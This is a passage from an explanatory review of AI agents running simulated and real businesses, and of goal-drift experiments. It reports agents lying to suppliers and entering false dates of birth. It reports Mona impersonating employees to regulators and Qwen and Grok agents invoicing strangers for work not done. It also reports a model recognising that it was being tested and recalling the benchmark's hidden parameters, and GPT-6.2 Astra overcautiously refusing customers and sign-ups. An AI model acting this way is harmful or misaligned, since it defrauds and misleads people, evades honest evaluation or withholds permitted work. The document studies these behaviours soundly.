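In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026, in Chinese). The table adds September figures from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

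| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. No one has achieved that score, but the estimate suggests that the best model earns only about a quarter of what is possible.

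Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth. 新智元 reports that, according to Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 recognized that it was being tested and recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including the hidden numbers that determine how well each product sells. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, and it haggled so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Still, a model that treats every event as part of a test may behave quite differently in a real shop.

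### Notes and overcommitment in YC-Bench

If an agent in Vending-Bench sets the wrong price, it sees sales drop the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed *YC-Bench* so that mistakes take longer to show. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, with $200,000 and eight employees whom it can't replace. It accepts contracts from six clients and has to finish each one by a deadline. Every completed contract brings in money but permanently raises the pay of the employees who worked on it. It also builds the client's trust, which can halve the work needed for that client's later contracts.

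About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the promised payment. Dishonest clients offer good money and nothing identifies them, so the agent has to work out who they are from its failures.

The agent sees its last 20 turns and a page of notes it writes itself. If it doesn't write down which client deceived it, it will probably accept another contract from that client a few months later.

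He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. Only three models consistently finished with more than $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, the Chinese model GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 averaged just over $1 million. Two others made smaller profits on average, and the remaining seven lost money.

Note-taking was the best predictor of success. Opus rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. In about the first ten turns it mostly recorded how the simulation worked, and by about turn 25 it had listed clients to avoid. In two thirds of all runs, the notes never mentioned avoiding any client. But the number of notes alone predicted success poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more notes per turn than GLM-5 and ended with an average of only $103,000.

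Sonnet's main problem was taking on too many contracts at once, which He and colleagues call over-parallelization. Suppose each contract would take all eight employees three days and is due in ten. An agent that accepts one contract at a time finishes each on time. If it starts four together, the employees split their time four ways, so each contract takes 12 days and is late. The employees have worked just as hard, but the company earns nothing and pays four penalties. Postponing a contract would have done little harm, because its deadline starts to run only when the agent accepts it.

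The instructions explained how employees divide their time, but they also told the agent to run several tasks at once "when possible". On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. Over the run it averaged about seven contracts at once, and 7 of its 17 failed contracts would have succeeded with all eight employees on them. Sonnet broke its rule even though its notes were part of every prompt.

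### CEO-Bench and investments that pay back late

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company over 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It writes programs that search the company's database and use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and funding research. Its score is the cash it has at the end, and the run stops if the cash falls below zero.

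Much of what the agent needs to know is hidden. Each simulated customer has a maximum price they will pay and a minimum quality they will accept at any given price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for the money and cancel when it no longer does. The agent has to infer these limits from subscriptions, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. Meanwhile, competitors raise customers' expectations, tastes change, and the economy grows and shrinks.

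Costs often come weeks before any benefit, so an agent that judges its decisions by next week's cash would pass up profitable projects. Suppose the agent spends $200,000 on a research project that brings in an extra $1,500 a day from day 60 onward. On day 60 the project is still down the full $200,000. It breaks even around day 193, and by day 500 it has earned a profit of $460,000.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. The table includes a simple program that follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

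| | Cash after the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |

No other model finished above $1 million either, and four models went bankrupt in every run. Ranking models by their best run favors erratic ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events, so most of the difference between Sol's runs probably came from its own choices.

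The successful agents ran very different companies. Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end and was still changing its plan in the last weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol grew quickly, then let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. That made sense in a test scored only on final cash, but it would have left the owners of a real company without a business.

Agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the three weaker models. This is fairly direct evidence of planning ability, because a good forecast has to account for the delayed effects of earlier decisions.

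The choice of harness greatly affected the results. In the main experiment, a minimal harness cleared the model's history every simulated week and kept only the instructions and a file of notes. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the instructions in these harnesses suit software engineering better than management, though they couldn't examine the instructions fully. A programming agent should stop when the code works, but a business always has something else to check, so a habit of stopping could be harmful there.

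Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tried finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that most models are weak even at short-term goals. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that sensibly spent almost nothing would also have finished slightly below $1 million.

### What a simulation adds and removes

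A simulated year can take only hours to run. Runs of the first Vending-Bench took five to ten hours, and a year of YC-Bench took Opus 4.6 about 70 minutes. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so researchers can afford to repeat it. Repetition matters because the same model can behave very differently from run to run. If Backlund and Petersson had watched only one Sonnet run, they might have concluded either that the model would call the FBI over $2 or that it was better than a person at running the business, depending on which run they saw.

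The three simulations give different answers to the questions about feedback, time and memory.

| | Vending-Bench | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Sales figures every morning | Success or failure at a contract's deadline | Often weeks later, and indirect |
| When the clock moves | When the agent acts or skips to the next day | When the agent moves on to the next event | When the agent moves on to the next week |
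| Memory | 30,000 tokens and databases | 20 turns and a page of notes | One week of history and a file of notes |

Nobody corrects the agent in any of the three simulations, apart from the reminders to continue in Vending-Bench. The clock stops while the model thinks, so none of them tests temporal embedding. This makes little difference to the result for a vending machine, because a year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages comes to 8 to 16 a day, and a real machine could easily wait a minute for each.

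Simulated customers are a bigger simplification. In Vending-Bench, a formula determines how many items they buy. Suppose a can of soda costs the agent $1 and sells ten a day at a reference price of $2, and that raising the price by 1% cuts sales by 1% of that number. At a price of p dollars, the daily profit is

10 × (p − 1) × (2 − p/2)

Profit is $10 at a price of $2 and reaches its maximum of $11.25 at $2.50. The simulator then multiplies sales by factors for the weekday, the month and the weather, reduces them if the machine offers too many products, and adds random noise. These factors change how many cans the agent sells, but the best price stays at $2.50 all year. Real customers can ignore a business altogether, and most of the real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had no sales.

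YC-Bench and CEO-Bench also keep the instructions in the context window throughout, which makes it hard for a model to lose track of its goal. They therefore test goal drift less directly than a simulated trading task that researchers have used to study it.

### Long-term planning or a good routine?

Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for letting agents accumulate small successes fairly steadily. An agent buys stock, sells it within days and buys more, so it never has to accept a long period of losses for a later gain. They add that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real business would believe. Andon Labs' own examples support this second criticism. Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price, so an agent can end up with a higher balance because it lies more effectively.

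Andon Labs says that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 all use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find good prices. This also sounds more like a reliable routine than a long-term plan. But keeping up a routine is an achievement, because the models of early 2025 could restock a machine but often stopped doing it. Those of late 2026 continue for thousands of messages and find new suppliers when old ones close. The later models' scores are good evidence that agents have become better at keeping a goal and at replanning after a setback.

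In YC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash took hardly any notes and repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start the work and move the clock forward. It accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients and failed all of them, yet it never went bankrupt and nearly doubled its money, to an average of $394,000. Opus 4.6 worked out which clients to avoid and earned over three times as much.

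CEO-Bench is the hardest test of planning among the three, but a program following a routine beat every model there too. It kept its prices fixed for all 500 days, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted little except its computing capacity. The program had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of its rules in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas each agent had to find a good strategy while its money was running out. Its success still means that a high score doesn't require constant adaptation. The models lacked a quick way to discover which routine would work.

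Researchers can't tell from the final balance alone whether an agent is planning or repeating a routine, and *AutoVend* makes a similar point about business simulations. Forecasts like those in CEO-Bench help distinguish the two, and so does feedback that arrives after different delays, as in *MerchantBench*, a simulated online shop. Researchers could also change the formula that determines what customers buy halfway through the year without telling the agent. An agent with only a routine would keep charging $2.50 for its sodas, while one that understood why $2.50 had been the best price would notice the change in sales and start testing other prices.

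## Businesses run by AI agents in real time

In the simulated businesses, the clock stopped while the model was thinking. Since 2025, three companies have let agents run real businesses, where customers, suppliers and officials act on their own schedules. Most of these businesses lost money, for reasons that fall into five groups. An agent may lose or invent information (memory), act at the wrong time (timing), choose badly with the information it has (judgement) or mislead people (honesty). It may also meet an outside obstacle that has little to do with its abilities, such as a website that blocks automated visitors.

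### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs helped set it up. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people filled the shelves at its request. It kept notes because the full history of the business would not have fitted into its context window.

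Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, then resumed them within days. After an employee playfully requested a tungsten cube, others asked for metal objects too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid.

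These are mostly failures of judgement, but Claudius also invented things. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At the end of March it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When they replied that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that the date was 1 April, invented a meeting in which security had explained the episode as a joke, and went back to work. The emails to security suggest that its claims to be human came more from confusion than from an attempt to deceive.

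Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) covers a longer trial with several changes:

- Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the old model.
- Claudius got customer records, a better browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost.
- It had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.
- A second agent acted as chief executive, setting targets and ruling on discounts.

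Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic considered the compulsory checks one of the most useful changes. The chief executive agent was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. A second agent built on a similar model probably gives in to the same arguments as the first.

Both agents could still misjudge a situation badly. They were keen to sign a contract fixing the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, until an employee pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Anthropic introduced the newer models, the inventory system and the checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in a mid-2026 talk that the company's real vending machines had become workable about six months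 after a poor start, and that the company eventually found them too easy.

### A café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of about $21,000. Human baristas made the coffee and received their instructions on Slack.

Mona handled the preparations well. According to Euronews (2026), it designed the menu, found suppliers, obtained permits, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that it arranged electricity, internet access and a permit for outdoor seating. Each of these tasks has a clear end, and finishing a day late usually does little harm.

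Mona handled daily deadlines much less well. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, although the café has only a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, which the café had no stove to cook. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. They began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

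Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes Mona's ordering errors to its context window. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no record of placing it. This could explain the four first-aid kits, which look like one sensible purchase made several times. It doesn't explain the eggs, because even a perfect record of past orders would not have shown that the kitchen had no stove. It also doesn't explain the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, which Mona bought for sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, even though canned ones are a poor substitute. Nor does forgetting past purchases explain a late bread order.

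A stock list that the agent has to check before every order would prevent most duplicates, much as the inventory system helped Claudius. But written records don't help if the agent doesn't consult them. In Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder before the dismissal.

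Mona's worst known failure of honesty was impersonating two employees in emails to city regulators, an incident reported in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

### Did the café succeed?

The title of the PYMNTS article refers to sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in the first two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, from May, sounds far gloomier, reporting sales of $5,700 but less than $5,000 left of the original budget. The two reports are compatible because revenue is different from the money left after buying equipment and supplies. Some of that spending was a one-off opening cost.

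By early June, the café had paid suppliers about $15,000 and taken in about $9,000, leaving it about $6,000 down before fixed costs. The first two weeks accounted for about half of those sales, which suggests that many early customers came out of curiosity.

Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, saying that Gemini had ordered too much and was easy to fool. For example, when a customer wrote to say they had been given a 99% discount, Mona explained how to have a barista apply it. GPT-5.5 was much harder to fool, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Results improved modestly. Lukas Petersson warns against reading this as a comparison of the two models, because Gemini ran the café during the launch publicity and GPT-5.5 took over under different conditions.

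Later results were worse. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Tokens also used up most of the revenue at the San Francisco shop, which runs on Claude models. Between 4 March and 22 June, the shop made 512 sales worth $17,194 and used $15,744 worth of tokens, leaving less than $3 per sale for goods, wages and rent.

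### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with fewer restrictions. Seven agents, each running on a different model, received $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." They had 72 hours of wall-clock time.

None of the agents found a customer. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their money and used about $2,800 worth of tokens.

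The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for faults. It emailed free reports to project owners until its email services blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so it could use invoices to reach people instead. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work that they had not ordered and it had not done. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that this was a legitimate way to sell. The agent running on Grok 4.5 collected addresses from an online forum for job seekers and emailed them offers to rewrite their CVs. After it reached its email limit, it also turned to invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing, and cancelled all the invoices.

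Most of the agents were asleep more than half the time, meaning they had set the harness not to call the model again until later. One agent, running on a model called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a single agent had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app with 61 users. It made sensible improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot-detection software kept it off the main forums, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements. The computer ran out of memory and froze for three hours without the agent noticing the cause. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times. Finally, it spent $99.50 on a service that supplies testers and set up the order to give them a reason to buy the app, which meant it was paying people to become customers.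 The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

### Fifteen online businesses

Andon Labs tried to rule out spam in its Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Three models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models could not contact anyone who had not approached them first. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds readily and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The table shows the results after 77 hours.

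| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra won because it spent so little. It bought only $65 of advertising per business and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026, in Chinese) reports Andon Labs' remark that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

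GPT-5.5 had made a related mistake in the Stockholm café. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because it found no past sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. To find out whether people would buy coffee at 7 a.m., a manager has to open at that hour for a while and risk losing money.

Whether such a test is worthwhile depends on how long the business will continue. Suppose a test takes a week, costs $100, and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a change that earns an extra $50 a week. If the trial ends with the test, the best choice is to do nothing. Over a year, the expected gain is 0.2 × $50 × 51 weeks = $510, about five times the cost. Astra's passivity would be a serious fault in the owner of a lasting business, but it was close to the best strategy for a 77-hour contest, in which an agent that spent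 nothing would have beaten it by $89.

Fable took in $698, mostly from reports that builders need for energy permits and from printed programmes for funerals. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15, at $338, but also the largest loss, at $503, so it must have spent about $841. Fable had made a profit in Vending-Bench 2, but customers there arrived without advertising.

The three models differed most clearly in how they dealt with sign-up forms. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and made 21 requests for human help. Neon completed tasks that the other two tried to hand to a person, but it twice entered an invented date of birth and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date, which it called "a false statement about identity". The forms are made for people, who have a date of birth, so an honest agent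 may get stuck where a dishonest one gets through. Ranking agents by independence alone would therefore favour the dishonest one.

### Waiting and acting too soon

The table sorts the main failures in the four trials by type.

| | Office shop | Café | Seven agents | 15 online businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Invented colleague and payment account | Repeated orders | No clear example | No clear example |
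| Timing | No clear example | Late bread orders | Sleep for most of the trial | Customers refused over the delivery deadline |
| Judgement | Sales below cost | Eggs without a stove | Offers that nobody wanted | More spent on advertising than it brought in |
| Honesty | Claim to be human, probably from confusion | Emails in employees' names | Invoices for work not done | False dates of birth |
| Outside obstacles | Customers angling for discounts | Customers claiming discounts | Email limits | Forms designed for people |

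Memory failures are clearest in the two trials that lasted a month or more. This would be expected if the failures happen when old events drop out of the context window, but the shorter trials also mostly used newer models, which could also explain the difference.

The timing failures have little to do with how fast a model produces an answer. A café has hours to order the next day's bread, and a model needs at most a few minutes. Mona had to order before a certain time every day, and a fixed daily reminder in the harness might have been enough. These businesses ran in real time, but they were only a mild test of temporal embedding, because almost nothing important changed while the model produced one answer.

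Sleeping is harder to judge, because an agent waiting for replies to its offers may have nothing useful to do, and calling the model every minute costs money. Muse slept for 40 of the trial's 72 hours, which did less harm than the messages and invoices that other agents were sending. But all seven agents together bought only 76 views of their advertisements, and they could have used the time to find out what people wanted. A harness that wakes an agent for every new message doesn't solve this problem, because some opportunities can be found only by searching.

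Some agents acted before they could have learned anything. One changed its price six times in 12 hours, which left each price in place for two hours on average. If 2% of visitors buy, an agent needs about 150 visitors to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one sale. An app with 61 users will not get that many in two hours, so the agent was reacting almost entirely to the approaching deadline.

### Few runs, no people and very little time

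The seven agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors, which also weakens the case against them. In MMM-Bench, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something. At that rate, the chance of selling nothing to 11 visitors is 0.983¹¹, or 83%. The agents failed to attract visitors, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the quality of their products.

MMM-Bench had more sales, but five businesses per model are too few to rank the models reliably. Fable's average loss was $113 larger than Astra's. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about $88. One more bad idea from Astra or one fewer from Fable could have reversed their order. The gap between Astra and Neon is clearer, at about three times its standard error.

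None of the four trials gave the same job to a person. Faisal mentions that advertisements run by people typically turn about 4% of clicks into purchases, more than twice Fable's rate. Fable's 11 sales would have taken about 650 clicks at its own rate, so at the human rate it would have made 26 sales. If the 15 extra orders had been of average size and cost nothing to fulfil, they would have brought in about $950, nearly enough to cover the $1,013 that Fable's five businesses lost. This fits Andon Labs' view that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. However, the 4% figure presumably includes established businesses with familiar names, so a person with $1,000, an unknown website and 77 hours might do no better than Fable.

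A person would probably also lose money over three days. New businesses pay for advertising and equipment before they have regular customers, and MMM-Bench took place just before Christmas, when demand is unusual. The short trials are better evidence about conduct than about profit, because a few days are enough to show that an agent will invoice strangers for work that was never done.

The café has been open long enough that its results are harder to blame on a short trial. But it is only one café, and its low November sales could be due to the location, the prices, the season or the manager. Opening a second café with a human manager would help separate these causes.

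### A trial lasting several months

A better trial would give agents and people the same starting money, rules and tools, and assign business ideas to them at random. It would need many businesses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two groups, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

businesses, where s is the standard deviation of the results within a group. For Fable's five businesses s is about $171, so detecting a difference of $100 takes about 46 businesses per group. Results would spread out further over several months, and the number would rise unless the differences between the groups also grew.

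The cost helps explain why nobody has done this. The San Francisco shop used about $143 worth of tokens a day, and the seven agents averaged about $133 each. At $140 a day, 46 agents would use about $580,000 worth of tokens in three months. The comparison should also include the wages that the 46 people in the other group would expect, because an agent whose business earns slightly less than a person's may still be the cheaper manager.

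Andon Labs is trying a less expensive way to repeat events. It copies the full history of a real business up to some moment, then continues from there in simulation as many times as needed. The company developed the method after an agent at one of its radio stations played a marching song associated with the Nazis at a listener's request. It replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The real incident alone could not have shown how often each model would play it. The method works well for a single decision, but after a few simulated weeks the customers are as artificial as those in Vending-Bench.

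Several months of real trading would show whether customers come back and whether early spending pays off. They would also test memory properly, since an agent would have to apply in March a policy it wrote in December. Agents and people could swap businesses halfway through, so that each ran some at launch and some after the novelty had worn off. If the organisers opened all the necessary accounts beforehand, the result would no longer depend on whether an agent could complete sign-up forms.

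The organisers would also have to record every correction. Mona's baristas objected to the eggs, an Anthropic employee stopped the onion contract, and Bottleneck Labs shut down two of its agents. Human managers also rely on colleagues to correct them, so the useful figures are how many more corrections an agent needs than a person in the same job, and how many of its mistakes nobody catches in time.

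## Experiments on whether agents keep their goals

To test whether agents keep their goals, researchers have built tasks in which each action clearly either serves the goal or doesn't. Losing money doesn't show that an agent has abandoned its goal, because it may still be pursuing the goal badly.

An agent can lose its goal in four ways. It may forget the goal because the text stating it has dropped out of the context window, as Mona's old orders did at the café. It may switch to another goal while the original instruction is still in the window. It may stop early, because it gives up or wrongly believes it has finished. Or it may keep the words of the goal but change what counts as fulfilling them. For example, when Sumner told the agents translating Bun to make the code compile, they filled it with empty placeholders. Chen and colleagues distinguish a shift in an agent's objective from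 a fall in the accuracy of its actions, and name context compression as one cause of the shift.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents drift toward competing goals. They instructed a model to manage an imaginary firm's investments with one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the model received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one that served the goal of low emissions and one that served profit.

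They then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal. It read news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy investors and employees, and unrelated technical questions distracted it. If it began to buy the wrong stocks, it saw articles praising the fund's strategy. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal.

The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it put into them with pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. If the share is higher with pressure, the score is zero. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

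When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models had drifted from it after 30 steps. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift, so some of it may have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions. A human manager whose investors kept complaining about pollution might also conclude that they wanted something other than maximum profit.

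In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary means, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then notice that it had reached this point and return to minimising emissions. The temporary phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. The longest represented 16 years but took up only about 90,000 tokens. In this version, the researchers also measured drift through inaction, meaning the agent's failure to sell the polluting stocks it had bought earlier.

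Every model except Sonnet drifted more as the temporary phase grew longer, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Its one notable failure was not selling old stocks, for which it scored 0.72 when the researchers combined the longest phase with pressure. The other models also failed to sell old stocks more often than they failed to buy the right new ones. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, Sonnet always gave the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini usually gave the competing goal or a mixture of the two.

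### Agents that copied their own past

The instruction stayed in the context window throughout, so the agents never lost access to it. Arike and colleagues varied the setup to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with equally long filler text, most drift scores fell sharply, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's past actions with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. When they cleared the context before the return to the original goal but kept the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer grew with the length of the temporary phase.

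They attribute the drift to pattern-matching. The more examples of its own past behaviour a model reads, the more likely it is to continue in the same way. They call the nonsense experiment only suggestive, because most of its correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. But the explanation fits the finding of Sinha and colleagues that a text full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. It also creates a dilemma for harness designers, because clearing the context removes the examples the model would copy but can also remove the goal unless the harness puts it back.

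In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models and very explicit instructions. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift in 30 steps of pressure. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, both answering without long reasoning, continued in the wrong direction. Sonnet with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

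In another experiment, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen and the version of Sonnet without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Copying past behaviour would explain both this failure to switch and drift, although they look like opposites.

How much a model inherits also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in the right order, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

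### Values from training

A model's training can also give it preferences that compete with its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave programming agents 12 requests in random order and one standing rule. In one case the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. The code contained comments with arguments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

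Many engineers would be glad that the agent insisted on the security check, but anyone who can add comments to the code could exploit the same weakness to persuade an agent to ignore a legitimate instruction. The preference also isn't universal, since Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it after comments argued that the full data were more useful.

### Long builds by the models of late 2026

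These experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones by having them build browser games from an empty folder. A build took hours and about a thousand model calls, and the harness compressed the context several times. A language model then judged whether actions sampled from each quarter of the run still served the task. It judged that 100% did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's lapses broke rules about how to work, such as writing code when it was supposed to be planning.

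In the last quarter of large games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in only 91.4% of its actions. Nearly all the departures still served the goal, and they typically added work approved after Sol wrote the plan. Scoring Sol on how closely it followed the plan would have penalised sensible replanning.

Forgetting therefore seems rare in builds that last a few hours. The study is less informative about attraction, because nobody tried to tempt the agents away from their goal, and about stopping early, because an agent that has stopped produces no more actions to judge. The agents were told to continue until the game met all its acceptance criteria, yet the best agent averaged only 64.7 out of 100 on them. Some of the missing work was probably too difficult, but the agents may also have thought they had finished.

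A change in what a goal means is harder to detect. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tries to distinguish abandoning a plan from applying it to the wrong object. Agents played ARC-AGI-3 puzzles while a program stored their plans. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the measured rate of abandonment rose from 0% to 100%, but the rate of applying a plan to the wrong object stayed at 0%.

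This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the runs without the store, Arjmandi compared the agent's actions with a plan that the full system would have made. The agent never saw that plan, so its failure to follow it is unsurprising. Ordinary code also checked which object each action hit, so the agent had little chance to show the other failure. None of the 52 runs completed a level.

### PushBench and the missing items

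*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents stop too early. Each task requires a set number of items, and the agent succeeds only when a separate program, the verifier, has accepted that many different ones. Suppose an agent has to find ten files and submits 12 names, of which three are repeats and one is wrong. The verified count is eight. If the agent then reports that it has found 12 and stops, PushBench records a false completion and a reported-count error of (12 − 8)/10 = 0.4.

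One type of task requires 10 to 100 files or similar items from a software project. The other requires 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking a data file or correcting a file's description. Each item is fairly easy, so failures are more likely to come from losing track than from lack of skill.

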